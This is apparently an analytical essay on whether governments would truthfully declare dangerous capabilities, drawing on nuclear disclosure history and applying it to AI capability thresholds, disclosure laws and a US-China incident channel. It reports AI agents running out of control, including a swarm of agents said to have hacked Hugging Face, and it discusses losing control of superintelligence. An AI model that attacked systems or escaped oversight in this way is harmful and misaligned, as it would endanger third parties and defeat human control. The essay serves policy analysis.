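Imagine used cars with engine scores from 1 to 10, all equally common. Each seller can show a genuine certificate or say nothing. If buyers assume that a car without a certificate is average, they value it at 5.5, so every seller with a score of 6 or more shows the certificate. The remaining cars now average 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 show theirs too. The average falls to 2, then to 1.5, until only sellers with a score of 1 have no reason to show a certificate. Buyers end up assuming the worst about anything a seller leaves out, so sellers disclose everything.

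Senior American officials reasoned in much this way about Iraq. They mistakenly inferred from its obstruction of inspectors that it had weapons to hide.

### What the result needs

The salesman in Milgrom's model can prove what he says, and the buyer can tell when he is holding something back. A government that shows inspectors an enrichment plant still cannot prove that it has no other, because it cannot show them every building in the country at once. Iraq had also destroyed the records that might have supported its denial.

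Buyers also agree that a higher score is better, whereas a state's audiences may want opposite things. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, an article in the Journal of Theoretical Politics, models a country with two possible enemies. One would attack if the country looked weak, and the other if it seemed to be growing strong. In some conditions the country does best to leave both unsure of its strength. The Iraq Survey Group thought Saddam Hussein was in a similar position between Iran and the United Nations.

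The seller must also know the score. Suppose half the sellers never had their engines tested, and buyers cannot tell which half. Untested cars still average 5.5, so a missing certificate is weaker evidence of a low score. Sellers who know their score is 4 or less can now stay silent and pass as untested, and cars without a certificate average about 4.6. Similarly, a government that has tested its capability and disliked the result can stay silent and pass as one that has not tested.

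Showing a certificate costs the seller nothing, but a state may have to expose military secrets to prove its status.

Finally, unlike a car buyer, the listener may not want to know the truth. American officials in the 1980s did not want to treat Pakistan's silence as a confession, because an admission would have forced them to cut off aid. The listener may also intend to act the same way whatever it hears, as Saddam believed the United States would.

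### Ambiguity in place of a weapon

Baliga and Sjöström (2008) argue in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* that ambiguity sometimes helps the stronger side too. In their model, a small power decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail, and then whether to let in inspectors, who never make mistakes. A big power decides whether to attack. Its leader may be a dove, who never attacks; a hawk, who always attacks; or an opportunist, who attacks a small power known to be unarmed but is normally deterred by one known to be armed.

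Inspectors who always reveal the truth give an unarmed small power a strong reason to arm, because they show the opportunist that it is defenseless. Without inspections, the opportunist may hold back because it can't be sure the small power is unarmed, so the small power has less need to pay for real weapons. The big power knows less but faces a smaller chance of a new arsenal. When weapons are costly enough, every kind of leader in the big power prefers this to full disclosure.

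The argument holds only if weapons are moderately expensive. If they cost so much that even an exposed small power would not build them, the big power should insist on inspection. If they are cheap, the small power will probably build them anyway, and an opportunist would rather know whether it has succeeded. Ambiguity may also hurt the small power, because some opportunists will attack without realising that it is armed.

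To explain why a small power that has weapons might not show them, Baliga and Sjöström add a small chance that its leader would share them with terrorists. Inspectors can verify a weapon but not a leader's character, and the big power may take the decision to reveal a weapon as a sign of the dangerous kind of leader, so a truthful disclosure could provoke an attack. A North Korean vice-minister expressed a related fear in 2004, when he told visiting American scientists that a report that his country had nuclear weapons might cause the United States to act against it.

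The model also allows an outcome in which the small power always discloses, so it explains how ambiguity can last but not when to expect it. The historical support is thin. Israel used ambiguity in place of an announcement, but it still built the weapon. Baliga and Sjöström rely on Iraq as an example of a state using doubt instead of weapons, but historians now dispute that Saddam was bluffing. If he was, the bluff did not prevent the invasion.

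### Inspections that reveal too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) gives a different reason for refusing inspectors. An agreement to limit weapons needs enough monitoring to catch cheating, but monitoring can also reveal the inspected state's targets and weaknesses. If it reveals too many, the other side may do better by attacking than by keeping the agreement. A deal is therefore possible only if the inspected state can safely allow enough monitoring to catch cheating.

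In Iraq, any inspection thorough enough to rule out hidden weapons work may also have put Saddam in danger. His palaces were numerous and large enough to hide such work, so inspectors had to enter them, but he also lived there, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman point out that Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at sites connected with his personal security. They conclude that without this danger to Saddam, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and there would have been no war. The obstruction is better evidence that Iraq would have accepted inspection than that war would have been avoided, because Washington might still have wanted to remove Saddam even if inspectors had cleared every palace.

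In the early 1930s, the British navy opposed arms inspections because they would have revealed dangerously low stocks of war material. France relied on a British guarantee against Germany, and British ministers feared that France would stop believing in it if it saw how little Britain had. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, because spies could count those in the shipyards without inspections.

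Better inspection methods can sometimes solve the problem. When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban on intermediate-range missiles, Washington first asked for inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it could not accept them on its own territory. The 1987 treaty instead allowed a sensor at a Soviet missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the others.

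A neutral inspector could do something similar by reporting only whether a state had complied. But both sides would have to trust the inspector, and the CIA's infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq gave other governments a good reason not to.

### Secrets worth giving up

Some capabilities stop working once an enemy understands them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives the example of reported American efforts to disable North Korean missiles with cyberattacks. If North Korea learned which flaws the attackers used, it could fix them. But if the United States never mentions the capability, it cannot deter anyone with it.

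They suggest that a government ask how easily it could replace the capability and how easily the enemy could counter it. In the early 1980s the United States reportedly had a programme for disrupting Soviet military command systems. It kept the programme secret because the capability was valuable and the Soviet Union could have fixed the weakness cheaply. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, Washington released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to expose Moscow's false account. It had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air defence forces would have been slow to change their procedures. *Conceal or Reveal?* (2019), a fuller study by Green and Long, similarly finds that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they could duplicate it and when they doubt that the adversary can respond.

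A state can reveal only part of a capability. *Article Review 145* (Holmes 2020), a review of that study, suggests that a navy could show that it can hit ships at a certain distance while hiding the missile's technical details. An audience might then believe the claim without learning how to stop the missile.

By this reasoning, a country can fairly safely reveal that it has a nuclear weapon. The weapon still works once enemies know it exists, although they may be able to destroy it if they learn where it is. The diplomatic harm Israel would suffer by breaking its silence is therefore a better explanation for that silence than the need to protect military secrets.

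### Bargaining with a bomb not yet built

*Leveraging Latency* (2023), by the political scientist Tristan Volpe, examines how a state without a nuclear weapon can use its latency to extract concessions. Like Iran, such a state needs others to believe both its threat to build a bomb and its promise to hold back. As its enrichment or reprocessing capability grows, the threat becomes more convincing but the promise becomes less so. Volpe therefore expects a state to have the most leverage at an intermediate level of capability.

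This gives governments a reason to advertise modest capabilities and play down advanced ones. By 2025, Iran had advanced capabilities, and so a reason to play them down.

### A small model of the decision

These arguments fit into one comparison. A government that has a dangerous capability, or used to have one, gains by truthfully declaring it if

*D* + *C* > *P* + *A* + *S*

where each letter measures what changes if the government declares instead of staying silent. *D* is extra deterrence, *C* is concessions, *P* is the penalty, *A* is the added risk of attack, and *S* is the damage from secrets that the proof exposes. To calculate *A*, multiply the increase in the chance of attack by the harm an attack would do, here set at 50 units. The other numbers are invented too, and serve only to show how the terms interact.

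| | Armed, with a powerful friend | Armed, isolated and already under sanctions | Already disarmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra deterrence (*D*) | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Concessions (*C*) | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Penalty (*P*) | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Added risk of attack (*A*) | 2% × 50 = 1 | 8% × 50 = 4 | 0 |
| Secrets exposed (*S*) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **Gains minus losses** | **−7** | **+4** | **+4** |
| **Best choice** | **Stay silent** | **Declare** | **Declare** |

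Israel resembles the state with a powerful friend, which would lose slightly by declaring even if there were no penalty (2 − 1 − 2 = −1). Others already believe it has the bomb, so confirming this adds little deterrence. Waiving sanctions would therefore not be enough to get it to declare.

North Korea in 2005 is closer to the isolated state, which had few benefits left to lose. South Africa in 1993 and Libya in 2003 are closer to the disarmed state, though Libya had only agreed to disarm and never had a bomb. Pakistan moved from the first column towards the second after it lost American military aid, and India's 1998 tests then made a visible deterrent more valuable.

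The isolated state's choice depends heavily on the risk of attack. If there were no such risk, it would gain 8 units by declaring. It should therefore stay silent if declaring would raise the chance of attack by more than 16 percentage points. Iran had enemies able and willing to bomb it, and could easily have expected openly claiming a weapon option to raise the risk that much. It had reason to prefer a hint from a former official, which offered some deterrence at less risk.

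The formula fits other cases badly. India accepted new penalties in 1998 partly to claim the status of a nuclear power, and the formula has no term for prestige. Baliga and Sjöström also leave prestige out, and note that ambiguity could not last if prestige mattered too much. Argentina disclosed its enrichment plant in 1983 to reassure Brazil, not to deter it or extract a concession. The formula can cover this case only if a declaration can lower the risk of attack, which would make *A* negative.

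A more basic problem with the formula is that it works only if people believe truthful declarations, and they did not believe Iraq's later denials. Besides telling the truth or staying silent, governments can lie, as North Korea did in its 1992 account of its plutonium. Lying looks worthwhile to a government that expects inspectors to miss the evidence, as North Korea apparently did.

A formula with five adjustable numbers can make almost any decision look sensible afterwards. A better test is whether a government's behaviour changes when one of the terms does. Pakistan was candid in private about its bomb cores after the aid cut-off, which fits the formula, but it did not publicly declare a weapon until India's tests eight years later.

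## AI capability levels and how they are declared today

No treaty requires a government to declare that an AI system in its country has crossed a dangerous capability level. The closest equivalents come from companies, several of which have published capability levels for their own systems since 2023. Some have announced that a system has reached one of these levels, or might have. Lawmakers in Europe and California have since required developers to report to public authorities, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents.

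### Where three companies draw the line

Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude systems, published the first such policy in September 2023. The version in force in May 2025 sorted systems into AI Safety Levels. A system needed third-level protection if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision and informed the board. The company then had to strengthen its filters against misuse and its protection against theft of the model. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. The company no longer promises to always hold back a system whose safeguards aren't ready, but it does promise to publish regular risk reports.

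The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out two capability levels. A High system could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical system could open new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In cybersecurity, a system reaches High if it can carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-protected target, or can find and exploit important flaws automatically. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. The framework requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a High system and during the development of a Critical one.

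Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels and last revised them substantially in September 2025. It sets lower alert thresholds so that its tests give warning before a system reaches a critical level. Once a system passes an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and plan a response, and an internal governance body decides whether the safeguards are good enough for release. The company aims to inform governments if a system has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated risk to public safety. This is only an aim, but few company policies link a threshold to informing governments at all.

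All three companies judge their own systems, although Anthropic and OpenAI have recently let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Their levels depend on words such as "significantly" and "meaningful", and on the baseline for comparison. OpenAI asks how much a system helps a novice beyond the tools available in 2021. A company that compared its system with today's internet, which includes other AI systems, would find a smaller effect and might place the same system below the threshold. The IAEA, by contrast, applies the same significant quantity to every country.

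### "Cannot rule it out"

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with AI Safety Level 3 protections. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company explained that it had not determined whether the model had crossed the weapons threshold, but could not rule this out as it had for every earlier model.

In one of the tests behind that decision, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's system card, a report on the model's tests, people with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. The model clearly helped people write better plans, but the test did not show whether a novice could carry one out, and nobody could responsibly run the experiment needed to find out.

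Two months later, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser, as High in biology and chemistry, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it did the same in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming system. Google DeepMind reported in August 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had passed the alert threshold for weapons assistance, and added safeguards while it investigated further.

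This caution partly reflects how the tests work. If a system with good tools fails the easy steps of an attack, it probably cannot manage the hard ones, so testers can rule out the level with fairly little work. Once it passes the easy steps, they need much slower and more realistic tests to tell whether it has reached the level, but the company usually wants to release it within weeks.

A precautionary declaration is little more burdensome than silence for a company that was going to add the safeguards anyway, but it is less informative than a plain yes. A foreign government that reads "we cannot rule it out" does not learn whether the system falls just short of the level or far exceeds it. The wording is as ambiguous as Salehi's remarks about car parts, although Salehi presumably knew more than he said and the company may not know the answer. If later tests settled the question, the company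 could keep the cautious wording, and outsiders would find it hard to notice the change.

### The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so much better at hacking than earlier models that it would not offer it to the public. Instead, it gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. According to the model's system card, Anthropic's scaling policy did not require this restriction, so this declaration, perhaps the best-known of a dangerous AI capability, did not report that a model had crossed a defined level.

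The claim covered both finding flaws in programs, such as a missing check on the length of a message, and writing exploits, which are code that uses such flaws to take control of a computer. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on the Firefox browser, the model produced working exploits 181 times, while its predecessor produced two in several hundred attempts.

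The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos Preview on a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. The model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But nobody was defending the network, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

Epoch AI, a research group, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published in June. It confirmed a jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, which would have put a model this capable around November. Epoch found the practical gain in finding flaws unclear. That skill is harder to judge from a list of discoveries, because the number of flaws a model finds depends on how much is spent on searching. It is hard to know which flaws only the new model could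 have found unless someone gives an older model the same budget and software.

Epoch's question was fair, because Anthropic had a reason to exaggerate. Calling a model too dangerous to release is good advertising, whereas Pakistan could gain nothing in the 1980s by telling Washington that it had a bomb. The outside evidence supports the core of Anthropic's claim, but not every impression the announcement created. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. The company had changed its mind about how to manage the danger without withdrawing its claim that the danger existed.

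### What the law makes developers report

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and it requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities.

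Engineers often estimate the number of operations needed to train a model by multiplying its number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) by the number of text fragments it learns from, then by six. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments would need 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Its developer would have to notify the European Commission, but California's frontier AI law would not apply, because it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

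Developers whose models exceed the EU threshold must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also signed a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, under which they define risk tiers by capability and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. This comes close to declaring a status to a public authority, although the companies don't have to publish the full report.

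California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act came into force in January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and summarise their assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Without this requirement, a company could keep its most capable system in-house and declare nothing. Although the maximum fine of $1 million is trivial for a company of this size, the act makes materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unlawful in themselves.

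Both laws use computing power to decide who must report, but largely leave companies to define which abilities are dangerous. Computing operations are much easier to count than abilities, but they are an imperfect guide. Through distillation, a developer can train a model on the answers of a stronger one and gain some of its ability with a fraction of the computation. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. China called the accusation groundless.

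### Washington and Beijing agree on an alarm

In Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it. On 20 September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent announced that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency", according to Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade consultations, Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

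Trump and Xi approved the plan in Washington later that week. Both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, due to meet again in November. China's one-page statement gave little detail, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but China's foreign ministry still called the talks an AI dialogue. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other.

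On 10 November Bessent gave more detail about what he expected from the coming meeting in Shenzhen. The two countries would set up the alert channel and exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They could share methods without sharing results, but if both tested models in the same way, a later declaration that a system had reached some level would mean much the same thing in both countries. China's public summary of the September agreement did not mention exchanging testing methods.

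A week later, the two governments had still not publicly defined a reportable incident, named the channel's staff or said what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one country could mistake the other's technical failure for an attack.

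It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. The governments had announced no separate date for it by 17 November. When the leaders met in Shenzhen two days later, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and Trump opposed global rules for AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His remarks in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) include nothing about a session of the dialogue or progress on the channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

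The agreement on human involvement concerns how the two armed forces will use AI, not what their systems can do.

### Incidents and capabilities

Even if the channel works well, neither government has to use it to declare a capability. Suppose a Chinese laboratory discovers in testing that its new system can break into most company networks. There is no incident to report as long as the system stays in the laboratory and harms nobody. If it escapes and shuts down a hospital in Ohio, Beijing ought to call Washington, but the harm will already be apparent by then.

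Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that he wanted common protocols for runaway AI agents and for non-state actors, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. These, too, are dangers that a government would notice when something went wrong.

An incident can still reveal a capability. In July 2026, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. After that, nobody needed a declaration from OpenAI to know that its agents could attack a real company. The attack made this capability public as a nuclear test would, except that OpenAI had not chosen the timing.

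In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union made a comparable agreement about nuclear accidents. They promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. Neither had to disclose how many weapons it owned. A possible nuclear detonation is a narrow and fairly recognisable trigger for notification. AI systems misbehave in minor ways every day, so two governments making such an agreement about AI would have to decide how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.

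| Arrangement | Trigger | What the developer or government reports | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policies | The company's own tests | A level reached, approached or not ruled out | The public, usually at release |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | A model above the line; serious incidents | The European Commission |
| California's act | 10^26 operations | The company's thresholds and risk assessments; critical incidents | The public and the state's emergency office |
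| US–China channel | A serious incident, with no public definition | The incident | The other government |

The last of these arrangements is the only one meant to inform a rival government, and the only one that does not deal with capability. Sun Chenghao, a security researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, nonetheless told Lim and Kok that it would be a step forward, because the two sides could use it before they trusted each other. He thinks it needs named contacts and an agreed way to classify incidents.

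The two countries' earlier hotlines set a discouraging precedent. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. They also point out that the plan gives companies no role. A company will often know first that its system has misbehaved, so the government may have nothing to pass on until the company reports the problem.

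### Chinese developers and regulators

Chinese companies have been slower to publish capability levels. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer, joined Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in promising to set out thresholds for severe risks by February 2025, but it had not published any by then. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic commitments to test their models for safety, but these did not specify a level of ability that would trigger a declaration.

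The closest Chinese counterpart to the American policies is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. Its red lines mark unacceptable capabilities, and its yellow lines give early warning. The laboratory's researchers then tested a range of Chinese and American models and found that none had crossed a red line, but they could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Anthropic had given much the same cautious answer in May, although the Shanghai researchers were mostly judging other developers' systems.

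Since 2023, China has required regulators to examine chatbots before companies offer them to the public. American federal law had no such requirement when China introduced the rule. But the registration tests mostly cover what a chatbot says, including on political subjects, rather than whether it can break into a network. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which Chinese standards officials published in September 2025, discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but it is guidance and does not require developers to announce that a model has reached a particular capability level.

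Beijing publicly supports cooperation in general terms. The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 28 September that China was willing to keep talking to the United States through the AI dialogue, but wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, according to Xinhua. China has objected to safety measures that could stop it from catching up with American developers.

Some Chinese models need no declaration because their developers publish the weights, the files that anyone with enough computers can use to run the model. A foreign government can then test the model without relying on the developer's word. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation downloaded several DeepSeek models and tested them on its own servers, without needing Chinese officials to grant access or vouch for the results. Such tests have to wait until the company releases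 the weights, and a company that fears the results can withhold them.

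## Would governments declare truthfully? The argument premise by premise

Pakistan denied working on a bomb while the truth would have cost it American aid. Israel has never confirmed its arsenal, and North Korea left plutonium out of its first declaration. Most of the governments that owned up had already decided to stop. A government with a dangerous AI system would have similar incentives, so nuclear history suggests that it would hide the system or leave its abilities unclear. That argument needs four premises:

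1. The government knows that an AI system under its jurisdiction has crossed a dangerous capability level.
2. Saying so would cost it more than it would gain.
3. It can stay silent, because the news will not come out some other way.
4. Other governments cannot check for themselves.

If all four premises are true, a truthful declaration is unlikely. But a government can't hide a capability it doesn't know about, and it loses little by announcing one first if it expects the news to leak. Declarations are also hard to check, which protects a government that lies but leaves an honest one unable to prove its claim.

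### Does the government know?

Inspectors can measure a stock of plutonium quite precisely, but tests of AI systems are much less reliable. Suppose a system has a one in twenty chance of breaking into a well-defended network on each try, and testers give it ten tries. The chance that all ten fail is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. An attacker who ran the same system a hundred times would have a better than 99 per cent chance of getting in at least once.

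More tries would reduce this error, but not the others. David Abecassis points out in *Refining MAIM*, an essay from MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI, that developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws. A model's abilities can also grow considerably after its main training, as engineers train it further or connect it to new tools, so a government's truthful denial could become false within months.

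Most of the people who run AI capability tests work for companies. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that firms built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. Pakistan's General Zia could demand an answer from the scientists at Kahuta because the state owned the enrichment plant. A president or prime minister who asks an AI company gets an answer from people who also have to reassure regulators and impress investors.

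Some governments may prefer not to know what their AI companies can do. American officials in the 1980s did not want an admission from Pakistan that they would have to report to Congress, and a ministry legally obliged to restrict a profitable company might also avoid asking. The assumption that governments know their own status is therefore much weaker for AI than for nuclear weapons. This ignorance does not make declarations more trustworthy, because a rival that later discovered an undeclared capability would find it hard to tell an honest mistake from a lie.

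### The price of an admission

India lost aid and loans when it tested its weapons, and Iran was bombed over its uranium. A government that declares an AI capability currently faces neither. No treaty forbids such a capability, so the government would not be admitting a breach, and its position would be closer to Argentina's in 1983 than to Iran's. Regulation does impose a burden, but mostly on the developer, which may have to strengthen its safeguards or delay a release. Anthropic accepted such burdens voluntarily in 2025.

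Export controls are more serious, but the United States imposed them without waiting for a Chinese declaration. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. In November 2026 the American government and AI companies also moved to stop chip smuggling, Chinese use of rented chips in data centres abroad, and the use of American models' answers to train Chinese ones, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*. Beijing should therefore consider only the extra penalty that an admission would bring. That penalty might be small, since so many restrictions are already in place, or large, if the admission persuaded Washington that the restrictions were failing.

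The most serious consequence that anyone has predicted is sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power would accept a rival building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The rival might use it to develop weapons that overturned nuclear deterrence, or might lose control of it and put every country in danger. Other states would therefore have reason to sabotage the project before it was finished. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

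They describe a ladder of escalation that begins with a state spying on developers. The state might then secretly corrupt a training run or make chips fail more often, and later move to overt cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. At the top, it would bomb data centres or threaten targets unconnected with AI. Burying a data centre would offer limited protection, because hackers and disloyal staff could still reach it, and construction could take three to five times as long.

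### Would sabotage work?

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a rival down. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have hit. A government that expected to gain lasting dominance might put up with a delay. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr add in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that a state loses much the same thing whether it gives up its project under threat or has it sabotaged.

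James Fearon, whose work on private information explains why states bluff, questions the motive for sabotage. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to free a country from the threat of nuclear attack. A better missile shield, for example, would not stop an enemy from smuggling bombs into cities. If leaders agree with Fearon, they have much less reason to fear a rival's lead in AI, and that lead may not justify the risk of war. But they might still attack if they wrongly believed that their nuclear weapons were about to become useless.

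Another dispute concerns what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors point to an "intelligence recursion", in which large numbers of AI systems design their successors without human researchers. Abecassis objects that a country could approach this in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that vague threats can deter too. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. This is a fair defence of deterrence, but vague threats also discourage candour, because a government that can't tell which admission would invite sabotage has reason to admit nothing.

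Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy puts rough numbers on the theory in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. The paper gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, it gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would set American development back by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent. But an American official deciding what to reveal would worry about the attacks whether or not the United States later backed down, and multiplying only the first two estimates gives a 42 per cent chance of those attacks. These are one analyst's judgements about a bid for superintelligence, so they are little guide to the risk of announcing a model that can break into company networks.

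Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the threat of sabotage will make states more open, because a government could accept inspection to avoid an attack. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state has to see that its rival has crossed a line before it can carry out the threat, and it cannot see that without the inspections the threat is meant to secure. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) predicts that a threatened state would instead spread false information to seem less advanced. Delaney similarly notes that if Washington expected effective attacks, it might do best to avoid racing visibly.

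The nuclear record supports doubts that governments would declare truthfully. After Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein expanded his nuclear work and hid it better. Inspection would appeal to a threatened government only if it trusted that openness would spare it, and Saddam came to believe that nothing he disclosed would end his punishment.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers made their projects very hard to sabotage by hacking or infiltration, rivals would have only missile strikes left to threaten. Some RAND analysts would rather reduce the need for threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, while Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, want the United States to become resilient enough to cope with a rival's advances. Either policy could also make declarations less risky,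 since a state that expects to survive its rival's progress has less reason to attack on learning of it.

### Could it keep quiet?

A company usually has to release a system to earn much from it. Thousands of people outside the company then start finding out what the system can do, so no government can keep those abilities secret for long.

A government can more easily stay silent about an AI system's abilities before the system is released. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, writes in the collection with Kreps that in about 2023 companies sometimes held finished models for many months. By 2025 their reports typically described outside testing that lasted days or weeks. Competition seems to have shortened the period in which a government could know about a new system before the public did. But a system that a company or an intelligence agency builds only for its own use has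 no release date, so its abilities could stay unannounced indefinitely.

Rivals might still learn of it from spies. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* reports that Soviet agents passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material from the American bomb project. Two separate agents sent Moscow the design of the plutonium bomb, which helped convince Soviet scientists that it wasn't a trick. Spying on an AI company would be easier if the aim was only to learn the system's status, because the spy would have to report only that the system had passed a certain test, not how it works. A rival would still want a second source, because employees exaggerate and governments plant stories.

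AI companies have not been well defended against attack. Brundage cites a reported hack of OpenAI in 2023 and a RAND study that found that leading developers were years away from reliably stopping sophisticated state attackers. Engineers also change employers and take what they know with them, and confidentiality agreements are hard to enforce against someone who has moved abroad.

A government can decide to speak because it expects leaks. On 11 August 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the United States published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had built the bomb. Officials thought the Soviet Union could easily get most of the information anyway, and they wanted to make clear what former project staff could discuss. Soviet engineers later used the report as a checklist of problems to solve.

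But a spy reports to a government, not the public, and that government may keep quiet to protect the spy. Both governments could then know about a dangerous system without acknowledging it, much as the United States and Israel have done with Israel's nuclear weapons.

### What a data centre gives away

Large AI data centres are hard to hide because they produce so much heat. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains how analysts estimate a site's capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite photographs, together with permits and hardware specifications. Cottier and Bye (2026) used this method in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI computers. The site has roughly 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's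 largest AI data centre.

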